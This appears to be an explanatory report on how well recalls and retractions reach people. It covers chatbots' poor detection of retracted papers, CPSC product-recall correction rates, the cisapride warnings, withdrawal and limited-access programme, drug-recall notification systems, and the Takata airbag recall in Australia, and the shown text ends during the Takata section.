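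That test was indirect because the prompt never asked about retraction, so the team also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of the claims may be true, since a retraction removes the support for a finding without proving the opposite. But the model also gave positive answers about a claim on the earliest known cheetah, which was based on a forged fossil and came from a paper retracted in 2012. Its answers about Covid-19 were more cautious, perhaps because of safeguards on prominent health topics.

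Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted helps only a little when the model can't look anything up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models, running offline, about 161 prominent papers retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 missed 84% and DeepSeek R1 missed 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, any detailed reason it gave was usually wrong. The models wrongly called unretracted papers retracted in only 55 of roughly 49,000 usable answers.

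Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues, in which false alarms were much more common than in Thelwall's. The reference list included retracted and intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with a record number of retractions, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers, but only about 4.5% of the other people's papers. The gap suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on the author's reputation. Thelwall gave his models no author names, which may be why he saw so few false alarms.

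A chatbot that searches the web can find a retraction notice, but in 2025 many didn't use it reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025, and published the results in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* in May 2026. For each paper they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, didn't get all five right for any paper. The standard was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. A more practical measure is how often a retracted paper appeared in the overview or article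 list without a warning, which happened for two of the 15 papers with Microsoft Copilot and eight with SciSpace.

Some research tools do better on a single well-known case. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes an earlier trial of eight tools with a widely publicised retracted paper, in which several of the tools that searched the web flagged the retraction. Tay also notes that better search may not help when users upload a PDF of a retracted paper themselves.

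All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date, and no comparable test of the models in general use at the end of 2026 seems to have appeared. Any model working from memory will still miss retractions that came after its training. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest checking the sources after the model has drafted its answer, since developers can't simply remove a retracted finding from a trained model. The provider of a hosted chatbot could add such a check for all its users at once.

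*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for testing whether AI research systems do this:

**score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used to support claims)**

A system that supports its claims with 40 citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Few papers are retracted, so a system that cites broadly might often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score is therefore useful mainly on disputed or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

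## US consumer product recalls: public announcements against direct notice

RetractoBot's emails made no detectable difference to citations, but writing to the owners of faulty products seems to be much more effective. According to figures from CPSC, the US product-safety agency, firms corrected about 50% of the recalled units in consumers' hands when they could contact virtually every buyer, and about 6% when they relied on a press release. Owners have more reason to respond than authors do, since the product is still in the house and the firm offers a repair or a refund. But these figures don't come from an experiment, and the customers a firm knows how to contact may be more likely to respond anyway.

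### From agreement to progress report

A recall normally follows a plan that the firm negotiates with CPSC staff. As staff explained at CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), the plan sets out how the firm will tell the public and lets the agency monitor the firm's work. CPSC asks shops to block sales of the product at the till and online. The agency can order a recall, but as of 2017 it had not done so for many years.

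The public announcement is either a press release or a recall alert. A press release goes out widely because the firm doesn't know who most of the buyers are and relies on journalists to reach them. A recall alert has similar wording but limited distribution. To qualify for one, the firm has to show that it can contact all or virtually all buyers by post, email or phone, and give CPSC a list of them. A firm that knows only some of its buyers issues a press release and also writes to the ones it knows, so the 6% figure probably includes some owners who received a letter.

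The firm then reports each month how many units it has repaired, replaced or refunded. CPSC's correction rates depend on these reports, which many firms file irregularly. GAO found that, among recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only about 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of the reports they owed. A quarter had filed fewer than half, and one firm covered ten months in a single report. CPSC also checks whether shops have taken recalled products off their shelves, but the number of checks isn't always in proportion to the danger. Two recalls had the same hazard class, similar numbers of injuries and well over a million units each, but CPSC made 70 checks for one and 11 for the other.

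### 65% overall, 6% in people's homes

Carol Cave, then a deputy director in CPSC's compliance office, presented results from 865 closed cases covering fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Firms had corrected about 65% of all units, but about 6% of the units that had reached consumers.

Suppose a firm recalls 100,000 heaters, with 70,000 still in warehouses and shops and 30,000 in people's homes. It recovers 90% of the unsold heaters (63,000) and corrects 6% of those in homes (1,800). The overall correction rate is 64.8%, but 28,200 faulty heaters remain in homes. A high overall rate may therefore mean only that the firm found the defect before it had sold many units. The split between shops and homes is invented, but 90% is roughly the rate Cave gave for manufacturers in 2016.

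Consumers respond more often to recalls of expensive products. Firms corrected about 4% of units that cost less than $20 and about 32% of those that cost $10,000 or more. Units that cost $1,000 to $4,999 were an exception, at 15%, because few consumers responded to one recall of about 1.6 million units. Without that recall, the rate would have been about 33%. One recall could change the rate that much only if the rates count units rather than recalls, so a few very large recalls may also strongly affect the 6% average.

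Secondary sources report the 6% in two ways, and both match the transcript. Registria (2018), which sells product-registration services, gives it as the rate for recalls announced only by press release, while Consumer Federation of America (2018), writing with other consumer groups, gives it as the average for all products. Cave first gave "around 6 percent" as the average at the consumer level for all product types, and later gave the same figure for press releases.

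The two rates could be this close only if recall alerts covered very few of the units in people's homes. If alerts had covered even 5% of those units, the average would have been 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 6% = 8.2%.

### How much of the gap the letter explains

Firms learn who their customers are from online and phone orders, warranty cards, service requests and loyalty schemes. These records are more likely to cover expensive goods and keen owners. At the workshop Walt Sanders, a consultant who used to work at CPSC, described a recall of bicycle frames that cost $8,000 each. The maker had a list of all 425 buyers and contacted every one, and in exchange the agency agreed not to issue a press release. Sanders called the recall very effective, but owners of such expensive frames would probably want a crack repaired however they heard about it.

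Price alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the most expensive goods had a correction rate well below 50%. A few unusual cases might explain more of it. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters each involved roughly 200,000 units, all of them with consumers. The firms had contact details for the owners, and response was very high. Cave credited the direct contact and the seriousness of the risk, since a faulty transmitter might not work when someone needed to call for help. If CPSC classed these recalls as alerts, which the transcript doesn't make clear, they could account for a large part of the 50%.

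Child car seats offer a better test. In 1993 US regulators began requiring manufacturers to supply a postage-paid registration card with every new seat. CPSC staff cite an evaluation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which found that registration rose from 3% before the rule to an average of 27% in 1996–2000. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. If the cards caused the whole increase, and did so only by letting firms contact more owners, then:

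**extra repairs per extra registration = (21.5 − 13.8) ÷ (27 − 3) ≈ 0.32**

That is about one additional repair for every three additional owners on the list. Careful owners who would have had the seat repaired anyway don't inflate this estimate, because they count in the repair rate both before and after the rule. Other changes during the 1990s, such as greater publicity for recalls, could inflate it, and the study had no control group. But the result suggests that direct notice causes much of the difference in CPSC's figures, though probably not all 44 percentage points.

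Public announcements reach some people. CPSC's staff study of 32 crib and stroller recalls from fiscal years 2010 and 2011 covered more than 13 million units, but firms reported only about 467,000 attempts to contact buyers directly. Fifteen firms that reported no direct contact still received more than 450,000 inquiries. Across the recalls, inquiries averaged 18% of units sold and corrections 15%. Some people may have inquired more than once, but most uncorrected units evidently belonged to owners who never contacted the firm. These owners had not heard of the recall, had not realised that it covered their crib or stroller, or had decided to do nothing, and a letter can help with the first two problems.

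### Refunds, repairs and registration

Owners who have heard about a recall must still decide whether the remedy is worth the trouble. CPSC staff say a refund is generally the fastest and easiest remedy for consumers, and they want firms to refund the full price and pay for the return. In the 865 cases, owners responded more often when they could choose between remedies, such as a refund or a repair. Staff also say that gift cards, store credit and free accessories increase participation, but gave no figures at the workshop.

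In *Product recall effectiveness and consumers’ participation in corrective actions*, Raithel, Hock and Mafael (2023) compared full and partial remedies in 217 CPSC recalls between 2001 and 2013. In a full remedy, the firm repairs, replaces or refunds the product. A partial remedy might be a repair kit that owners install themselves. After adjusting for price, number of units and other differences, full remedies were associated with correction rates about 11 percentage points higher. The advantage appeared mainly at firms with good reputations. Only 12% of the recalls offered a partial remedy, so the estimate relies on a small comparison group. In an experiment with 370 laptop owners, the average stated willingness to take part was 5.24 out of 7 for a full repair and 4.90 for a kit, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

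More serious hazards don't reliably lead to higher correction rates. Cave reported that, at every level of distribution, products staff had judged to be higher risk had lower correction rates than products in the agency's expedited programme. Raithel and colleagues also found slightly lower rates for the most serious hazards, although that result was statistically weak. One possible reason is that firms in the expedited programme act sooner, when more owners are still using the product and are easier to trace. In Raithel's data, products that had been on sale longer had lower correction rates. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the firm had announced the recall.

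Few buyers register a product when they have to fill in a card. A maker of self-assembly furniture told an earlier CPSC meeting that about 9% of its customers did so. Some people fear that the manufacturer will use their details for marketing. A home-shopping retailer, which had customers' contact details from their orders, reported a 60% response to its recalls. US law requires registration cards and an online alternative only for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs and strollers. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies want shops to offer registration at the checkout for many more products, with the option of recall notices by text message.

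Raithel and colleagues found no significant link between registration and correction rates, but they didn't know how many buyers of each recalled model had registered it. They measured registration by asking 581 people whether they had ever registered a given type of product, such as a bicycle. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether contacting registered owners works.

### What the correction rate leaves out

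GAO objects to relying on the correction rate alone because it misses owners who throw the product away. This matters most for cheap goods, since people are more likely to throw away a $10 toy than a $10,000 vehicle. Correction rates therefore rise with price partly because owners throw away cheap products instead of having them corrected. The difference in how many hazards remain is probably smaller than the gap between the 4% and 32% correction rates.

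Many products have also gone out of use before the recall. In the crib and stroller study, CPSC staff estimated that families were still using only 6.3 million of the 13 million units. Adjusting for this raised the average correction rate from 15% to 20%. (These are averages across recalls, so they can't be calculated from the totals.) The correction rate can also be too high, because CPSC counts a repair when the owner asks for the kit and doesn't know whether anyone installed it.

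Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the workshop, argued that CPSC was using the wrong measure. He wanted it to estimate how many units people were still using and how many hazards they had removed, including by throwing the product away or repairing it themselves. Those figures are closer to what matters, but CPSC would have to survey owners to get them. GAO suggested cheaper additions, such as counting direct notices and responses to social media posts. Those would show whether a message had reached people, not whether they had stopped using the product. Even if CPSC counted discarded products, the average correction rate would probably still be low. If four owners threw the product away for every one who accepted the remedy, a 6% correction rate would mean that 30% of the units had been remedied or discarded and 70% had not.

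The available data may also overrepresent successful recalls. Nancy Cowles of the charity Kids In Danger pointed out that CPSC had analysed only closed cases, and that recalls with a poor response tend to stay open. Cave replied that those cases would eventually close, but accepted that some problem recalls from the period could be missing. Outside researchers have even less data. Of the 338 recalls that Raithel and colleagues first selected, firms withheld the data for 121 as confidential. A later request covering 294 recalls from 2014 onwards had produced usable data on seven by May 2023.

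The 865 cases are also old, and they cover product defects, not breaches of specific safety rules. According to Product Safety Letter, nearly half of CPSC's recalls in 2025 involved such breaches, compared with about 14% between 2016 and 2020. The 6% average may not hold for those recalls.

### Recalled goods on shelves and in second-hand markets

Even unsold stock isn't always taken off the shelves after a recall. ByHeart, a maker of infant formula, recalled some of its products on 8 November 2025 and all of them on 11 November, after investigators linked them to infant botulism. FDA, which also oversees formula recalls, searched shops together with state and local authorities. According to an FDA statement quoted in Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025), they found the formula in more than 175 locations across 36 states, in one case over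 three weeks after the recall. State and local officials alone made more than 3,500 checks, so most shops had probably removed it.

On 12 December FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. Fortune (2025) reports that a Target store in New Hampshire sold the recalled formula on 16 November despite an electronic block. FDA wrote in its December press release that it had received no reports of the formula on shelves since 26 November. But in a 23 January 2026 update to *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), it wrote that it was still receiving such reports.

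The outbreak put 48 infants in hospital, and none died. The last illness began on 29 November, but symptoms can take several weeks to appear, so the dates don't show whether any infant fell ill from formula sold after the recall.

Direct notice can miss second-hand owners because the firm's records lead to the first buyer. CPSC staff estimated that about 37% of cribs and 27% of strollers were hand-me-downs or second-hand purchases. First buyers' addresses also become unreliable as families move, and 18% of American children aged one to four moved house in a single year. Manufacturers told CPSC that websites work better than other mass publicity for reaching second-hand owners long after a recall, but owners have to think to check them.

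According to CPSC, US law prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product, including one recalled voluntarily under an agreement with the agency. But a parent who sells a crib online may never have heard of the recall, and the law doesn't require owners to stop using a recalled product. Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026) describes a report by the consumer group US PIRG that cites injuries from toaster ovens and ladders after firms had recalled them.

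## Cisapride and drug recalls: warnings, tracing and removal from sale

A regulator can often stop the use of a prescription drug without reaching the patient, because a doctor has to prescribe it and a pharmacist has to dispense it, and either can refuse. A crib maker has to reach every parent. For five years US regulators relied on doctors and pharmacists to keep cisapride, a heartburn drug, away from patients whose hearts it could stop. In 2000 the manufacturer, in consultation with the regulators, took it off the market. Researchers measured prescribing after the warnings and again after the removal.

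### A drug that was dangerous for some patients

Janssen Pharmaceutica sold cisapride in the United States from 1993 under the name Propulsid. The drug moves food and acid through the digestive tract, and the FDA approved it only for night-time heartburn in adults with reflux disease. Some common medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin, block the enzymes that break cisapride down, so it builds up in the blood. It can then lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, and trigger an abnormal rhythm that may be fatal.

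By the end of 1999, the FDA had received reports of 341 cisapride users with these heart problems, 80 of whom died. *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride* (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001) lists 107 cases of torsades de pointes, a dangerous rapid rhythm, and 25 of cardiac arrest. Doctors report side effects voluntarily, so the true number is unknown.

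About 85% of the 341 reported cases involved patients with known risk factors, according to Janssen (2000). A warning looked promising because doctors could in principle identify most of the people in danger, but about 51 of the cases (0.15 × 341) would have remained even if doctors had kept cisapride from every patient with a known risk factor.

Janssen changed the label and wrote to doctors twice in 1995 and again in June 1998. The third letter, *Important Safety and Efficacy Information* (1998), announced a much longer boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Cisapride was now contraindicated (not to be prescribed) for anyone taking any of nine named antibiotics, antifungals, antidepressants and HIV drugs, or various other drugs that affect heart rhythm. It was also contraindicated for patients with kidney failure, heart failure, coronary disease or several other conditions.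 The warning's lists of drugs were marked "not comprehensive", so doctors couldn't rely on them alone.

### What the warning changed

*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the June 1998 warning with the year after it. The study used medical records from two managed-care organisations (health plans that oversee their members' treatment) and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. It covered 24,840 cisapride users before the warning and 22,459 after it, with some people in both groups. The share of users with a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% at one health plan, from 30% to 28% at the other and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The share was only slightly lower among patients who started cisapride after the warning, even though their doctors had no established treatment to disturb.

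Another study seems at first to contradict this. The conference abstract *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs in a US Managed Care Population* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000) covers the prescriptions of 38,757 cisapride patients from July 1993 to December 1998. About 3.7% of cisapride prescriptions overlapped with a contraindicated drug. The first letter, in February 1995, had no significant effect on this share, but it fell by 15% after the letter of October 1995 and by a further 30% after the letter of June 1998. The analysis adjusted for the season because antibiotic use peaks in winter.

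The full paper did not reproduce the 15% fall. *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications* (Guo, Curkendall and colleagues, 2003) analysed the same patients with an interrupted time series and found no significant effect from either of the 1995 changes. The June 1998 change significantly reduced the overlap, by about one percentage point (p = 0.045). The average overlap was 3.6%, so this was a relative fall of about 28%, close to the 30% in the abstract.

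The remaining disagreement with Smalley's team is mostly about what each counted. Smalley and colleagues counted *patients* with any contraindication, including heart and kidney disease. Guo and colleagues counted *prescriptions* that overlapped with a contraindicated drug, which is a much smaller problem and perhaps an easier one to fix. Suppose that 260 of 1,000 cisapride users have a contraindication, 40 of them because of another drug and 220 because of an illness. If a warning prevents 30% of the drug combinations and changes nothing else, 12 patients are safer and 248 still have a contraindication. The warning has cut dangerous combinations by 30%, but the share of users at risk has only moved from 26% to 24.8%. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 26% and the 30%.)

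The studies' populations also differ. Medicaid patients had twice as many contraindications as patients in the health plans, and Guo's study had no Medicaid patients. It also ended six months after the last warning, so it couldn't show whether the improvement lasted. Both studies had ties to interested parties. One of Guo's co-authors worked for Janssen. FDA helped pay for Smalley's study, according to AHRQ's *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, but the result was unflattering to FDA.

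Pharmacies may explain why compliance with the warnings improved more for drug combinations than for people with heart disease. In Guo's abstract, the same pharmacy dispensed both drugs in 97% of the overlaps, while the same doctor prescribed both in only 51%. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports 89% and 50% from another analysis of the same number of patients. In both analyses, the pharmacy usually had both prescriptions on file, but it would rarely have had a diagnosis of heart failure. Pharmacy claims from a large New England insurer are consistent with this explanation. Same-day dispensing of cisapride with a contraindicated drug fell by 66% after the June 1998 letter, which came with wide media coverage and a separate effort to inform the organisations that supply pharmacies with safety information. The October 1995 letter, sent without that support, had no discernible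 effect.

A warning can change behaviour and still leave more people in danger than before. Dutch pharmacies already had software that checked every new prescription for dangerous combinations. *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands* (De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues, 2002), which Janssen funded, compared cisapride users' actual use of the contraindicated drugs with the use expected if they took them as often as everybody else. The ratio of actual to expected use fell from 0.85 in 1994 to 0.55 in 1998, so doctors and pharmacists were apparently avoiding the combinations. Yet over the same period the time at risk rose from 40 to 63 days per 10,000 days of cisapride use, as doctors began prescribing far more clarithromycin, an antibiotic that treats a stomach infection common among the same patients. Some of those patients may have stopped cisapride while they took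 the antibiotic, which would make the rise look larger than it was.

### The end of marketing

In January 2000 Janssen and FDA made another attempt to reduce the harm, with a new label that recommended an electrocardiogram (ECG) and blood tests before treatment. FDA scheduled a public meeting for 12 April to discuss further measures, but the meeting never took place. On 23 March FDA announced that Janssen would stop marketing the drug, because general prescription access posed "unacceptable risks" despite the earlier efforts.

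After that day, Janssen continued marketing cisapride for almost four months, until 14 July, and expected pharmacies to have it until about mid-August. The company asked doctors to use the interval to reassess each patient. *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, cites FDA reports of 23 further deaths since the start of the year, which brought the total to 103. Some of those people may have died earlier, since reports often arrive late, but the delay clearly put patients at risk, which had to be weighed against the benefit of an orderly change of treatment.

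The best data on what happened next come from PACE, a Pennsylvania programme that pays for the medicines of older people with limited incomes. PACE sent a stronger warning on 24 March. From 10 April it refused to pay for cisapride unless a doctor requested a medical exception, and from 14 July it refused every claim. In *Changes in Related Drug Class Utilization After Market Withdrawal of Cisapride*, Glessner and Heller followed 2,464 people who had used the drug between January and early April. Only 4.1% received it through PACE between 10 April and 6 July. In the following three months 12 people (0.5%) did, all in the last days before the exceptions ended.

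These numbers exaggerate the effect somewhat. The researchers selected only people who had taken cisapride at the start, and some would have stopped anyway. Others may have paid cash, and there was no control group. But ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 4%, and the contrast with a two-point change after a warning strongly suggests that removal did much more.

Cisapride use had already dropped substantially before PACE stopped paying for it. Glessner and Heller take this as a sign that doctors responded to the stronger warnings. But the drop may also reflect FDA's announcement, made the day before the PACE bulletin, that marketing would end. A doctor who knew the drug would be gone by the summer had a reason to switch every patient, including those with no risk factor.

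Removal from sale also works faster for medicines than for cribs because patients use medicines up. The median cisapride prescription in the Dutch study lasted 30 days, so most patients would have needed a new supply within weeks.

### Supply for patients with no alternative

Janssen kept cisapride available to some patients through a limited-access programme, which began enrolling them on 1 May 2000 and treated the drug as experimental again. Citeline's *J&J Propulsid* describes three sets of rules. The first covered adults with reflux disease, severe chronic constipation, gastroparesis (a stomach that empties too slowly) or pseudo-obstruction (a bowel that behaves as if it were blocked). The second covered children with pseudo-obstruction, or with reflux that had resisted treatment and caused serious problems such as failure to grow. The third covered newborns who could not tolerate feeding.

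Patients had to have tried all the standard treatments without success and had X-rays or an endoscopy to establish the cause of their symptoms. Their doctor then had to check for the known risk factors with an ECG and laboratory tests, and repeat the ECG every three months for adults or every two months for children treated as outpatients. A gastroenterologist had to be involved, an ethics board had to approve the treatment, and the patient had to sign a consent form. The doctor also had to complete the form that the FDA requires of clinical investigators.

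Many of these conditions had never been on the label. Pink Sheet's *Propulsid Limited Access Program Allows Off-Label Use To Continue* (2000) points out that the programme covered more serious illnesses than the night-time heartburn for which FDA had approved cisapride. That makes sense if the aim is to balance benefit against risk, since people with ordinary heartburn have plenty of other options.

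No national count of the people who used the programme seems to have been published. Yale University's *Limited Access Protocol for the Use of Oral Cisapride* followed three patients. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Expanded Access Program* describes how the hospital offers cisapride, with the FDA's permission, to patients for whom other treatments have not worked. Neither source shows how often patients in the programme had heart problems, so there is little evidence that vetting made the drug safe enough.

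### What patients took instead

Former cisapride users did not take more of the drugs that reduce stomach acid, although Glessner and Heller had expected them to. Use of proton pump inhibitors, the main class, stayed at about 54%. Use of metoclopramide, another drug that speeds up the gut, rose from 7.6% of the group to 19.7% after PACE restricted cisapride, then settled at 16.4%. About 29% ended up with none of the stomach drugs the study tracked. Some may never have needed one, while others may have bought remedies without a prescription, entered Janssen's programme, gone into hospital or put up with the symptoms.

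Metoclopramide has its own risks, including restlessness, depression and tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Glessner and Heller considered its side effects more serious overall than cisapride's and worried about its increased use in a group with an average age of 80. They had no data on patients' health, so their study can't show whether the switch did more good than harm.

After the UK withdrew cisapride in July 2000 because of its effect on the heart, many British doctors turned to a different substitute for children, domperidone. In *Pro-kinetics prescribing in paediatrics*, Mt-Isa, Tomlin and colleagues found that domperidone prescriptions rose tenfold between 1990 and 2006, mainly after the withdrawal. They found no new safety problem in the children's records, but domperidone turned out to have a similar risk to cisapride. In 2012 the British regulator warned that the drug carried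 a small risk of serious heart-rhythm problems and sudden death, and it later restricted the drug.

Metoclopramide later received a boxed warning too, and that one seems to have worked better than cisapride's. According to *The metoclopramide black box warning for tardive dyskinesia* (2013), the share of gastroparesis patients taking the drug at a single practice fell from 69.8% before the warning to 23.7% after it. One practice is a small sample, though, and the warning may not be the only reason for the drop. Lawsuits against the manufacturers may have made doctors cautious, and the practice's gastroenterologists had an alternative, domperidone, which they prescribed more often after the warning.

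### Faulty batches and missed alerts

All cisapride tablets carried the same risk, so Janssen could withdraw the drug by name. A recall for contamination or mislabelling usually covers only certain batches, which manufacturers identify by lot number. Tablets from other batches look the same but remain safe.

Doctors and patients don't always hear about a drug recall. Claims Journal reports that Joshua Gagne of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues counted more than 1,700 US drug recalls between 2004 and 2011, of which 91 were Class I, the most serious kind. FDA's Recall Alert System, which sends notices to subscribers, covered 55 of the 91. MedWatch, FDA's other electronic alert service, covered 18 more. The remaining 18, or one in five, appeared in neither. The Recall Alert System sent about 2,900 announcements over the same years, but its subscribers still missed some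 of the most important recalls. Gagne wanted a service that sent out every Class I recall and left out the milder ones.

The study didn't show that the missing alerts hurt anyone. Pharmacies may have learned of the same recalls from their suppliers, and FDA said it had other ways to reach doctors. The figures are also old, and in 2012 FDA started a pilot in which it published drug recalls every week without waiting to decide how serious they were.

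### Why tracing matters

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and FDA built a more ambitious system to notify individual patients. It was designed to check for new recalls every night, search patients' electronic records for the recalled drug, and message anyone with a match. In *Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients*, Gadgil, Pavlakos and colleagues (2026) report that the software worked correctly in tests with invented patients and recalls, but the hospital decided not to use it.

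The trouble was that a hospital's medication list contains what the doctor prescribed, not what the pharmacy dispensed. It might show lisinopril (a blood-pressure drug) at a certain strength, but not which of several manufacturers made it or which batch it came from. The FDA's recall notices use codes that identify the manufacturer, but the hospital's codes don't, so a recall of one company's lisinopril would match every patient on that strength of the drug.

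Suppose that 1,000 patients at a clinic take the drug, 200 of them have tablets from the recalled manufacturer, and 10 of those have tablets from the faulty batch:

| What the clinic can trace | Patients it warns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and strength | 1,000 | 990 |
| Manufacturer as well | 200 | 190 |
| Batch as well | 10 | 0 |

All three versions reach the ten people who need the warning, but only the last avoids alarming anyone else. False alarms can do harm if they lead people to stop taking a medicine they need. Gadgil and colleagues also feared needless anxiety and too many calls to clinics. All nine patients who were shown the system said they would like to receive such messages. Five said they would contact their doctor's office as well as the pharmacy, although the doctor can't see the batch number either.

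Patients usually can't check whether their pills come from a recalled lot, because most American pill bottles have no lot number on the label. Gadgil and colleagues found that only Colorado, Delaware, Oklahoma, Wyoming and Puerto Rico require one. The FDA can't require it nationally because it has no authority over how pharmacists practise. A national network of pharmacy claims could have identified the manufacturer of a patient's pills, but it held no lot numbers and covered pharmacies used by only about 70% of UCSF's patients.

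Tracing is easier when one organisation runs both the clinics and the pharmacies. In December 2020 staff at a mail-order pharmacy of the US Veterans Health Administration found an antidepressant mixed into a bottle labelled as sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra. According to VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Response to a Medication Recall* (2022), the health system began its own recall two days later and required its hospitals to notify affected patients. The distributor announced a recall six days after that. FDA did not classify the recall until 30 December, two days after the final deadline for notifying patients, so waiting for the classification would have delayed the response by almost a month. The inspectors found that the process generally followed the rules, but they considered it a weakness that the two hospitals they examined recorded lot numbers with different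 software and procedures.

### Who has to act

The cisapride warnings left the drug on sale, so somebody had to notice the danger and refuse each time a patient at risk came for a prescription. Janssen removed the need for these checks when it stopped selling the drug, but patients with no risk factor lost it too, and some moved to medicines with other dangers. Limited access avoided part of that loss by providing cisapride only to patients whose doctors first showed that they qualified.

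Simply requiring doctors to request a drug can reduce its use, but it doesn't necessarily limit the drug to the right patients. Glessner and Heller had diagnoses for 225 patients whose doctors requested exceptions while PACE still allowed them. Of these patients, 73% had reflux disease and only 22% had gastroparesis, even though reflux has more alternative treatments. Some may have had unusually severe reflux. Janssen's programme addressed the selection problem by requiring evidence that the alternatives had failed.

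New Zealand kept cisapride on the market but, according to Medsafe's *Indication Changes for Cisapride* (2000), limited it to severe reflux and, in adults, gastroparesis, and required a specialist to make or confirm the diagnosis. Such limits depend on doctors following them, and American doctors had prescribed cisapride for gastroparesis when the label covered only heartburn. Janssen could enforce the conditions of its programme because patients regularly needed more tablets and, once pharmacies ran out, could get them only through the programme. Restricting a withdrawn AI model to approved users would likewise require the developer to control every source of access.

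## Takata airbags: a compulsory recall backed by vehicle registration

Many countries require car owners to renew their registration or have their car inspected, much as cisapride patients had to return for a new supply every month. Australia and Japan used these requirements to enforce the recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, the world's largest vehicle recall. Australia officially reported a completion rate of 99.9%. Manufacturers actually fixed about 90% of the cars, which is still very high for a recall.

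The faulty airbags contain phase-stabilised ammonium nitrate. In a crash, some go off with too much force and throw sharp pieces of metal at the people in the car. The danger rises with the car's age and long exposure to heat and humidity. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the airbags had been linked to 33 deaths worldwide by the end of the Australian recall, including one in Sydney in July 2017.

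### A deadline for manufacturers

Manufacturers began recalling Takata airbags voluntarily in Australia in 2009. The compulsory recall followed on 27 February 2018, after an investigation by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), according to its *Compulsory Takata airbag recall*. Manufacturers had to start recalling cars by 1 July 2018 and account for every affected vehicle by 31 December 2020, unless the ACCC agreed to an extension. The states and territories, which register cars, put pressure on drivers through their power to refuse or cancel a registration.

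Monthly figures from ACCC (2021) suggest that the compulsory recall order mattered, but that other factors did too. About 62% of all repairs came after February 2018. Yet the busiest month was September 2017, five months before the order, when manufacturers fixed almost 134,000 cars. Repairs had nearly tripled between July and August that year, probably in part because of the death in Sydney. That surge faded within about six months, and by February 2018 repairs had fallen to about 40,000 a month. Under the compulsory recall they climbed again, to 124,000 in August 2018, and stayed above 50,000 a month until October 2019.

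### What the 99.9% includes

The recall covered 3,059,763 vehicles. By 28 February 2021 manufacturers had fixed 2,746,043 of them, and 1,834 remained. The other 311,886 counted as "deemed compliant", meaning that the manufacturer had met its obligation although the car hadn't received a new airbag. ACCC divides them into four groups:

| Reason | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 |
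| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 |
| Owner did not respond | 58,198 |
| Owner could not be contacted | 40,741 |

Exported cars could also qualify, though the breakdown has no separate line for them.

The official rate adds the deemed-compliant cars to the repaired ones: (2,746,043 + 311,886) ÷ 3,059,763 = 99.9%. Without the deemed-compliant cars, the rate is 2,746,043 ÷ 3,059,763 = 89.7%. Even that may be slightly too high, because the commission's count of replaced airbags includes some that manufacturers had retrieved or confirmed as destroyed.

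A scrapped car no longer endangers anyone, so 89.7% understates how much of the hazard was gone. Leaving out the cars that were written off, stolen or long unregistered gives 96.5% (2,746,043 of 2,846,816), which seems the fairest single figure. The remaining 3.5% is about 100,800 cars, nearly all of which have owners who didn't respond or couldn't be found. The commission believes many of these cars are no longer on the road, but it doesn't know how many.

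"Deemed compliant" is a reasonable standard for manufacturers, which can't force owners to answer letters, but it is a poor way to count dangerous airbags. The Australian rules partly allowed for this by requiring manufacturers to replace any remaining airbag, even after the deadline. The commission was also working with registration authorities to stop deregistered cars from returning to the road without proof of repair.

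### Victoria and Queensland

At the end of June 2019, Victoria had the lowest completion rate of any state or territory, at 80.21%, and Queensland had the highest, at 87.75%. GoAuto's *Victoria, Mercedes-Benz off pace in Takata recall* (2019) attributes Victoria's low rate partly to its failure to pass a law against registering cars with Takata airbags, and reports that every other state and territory had changed its law.

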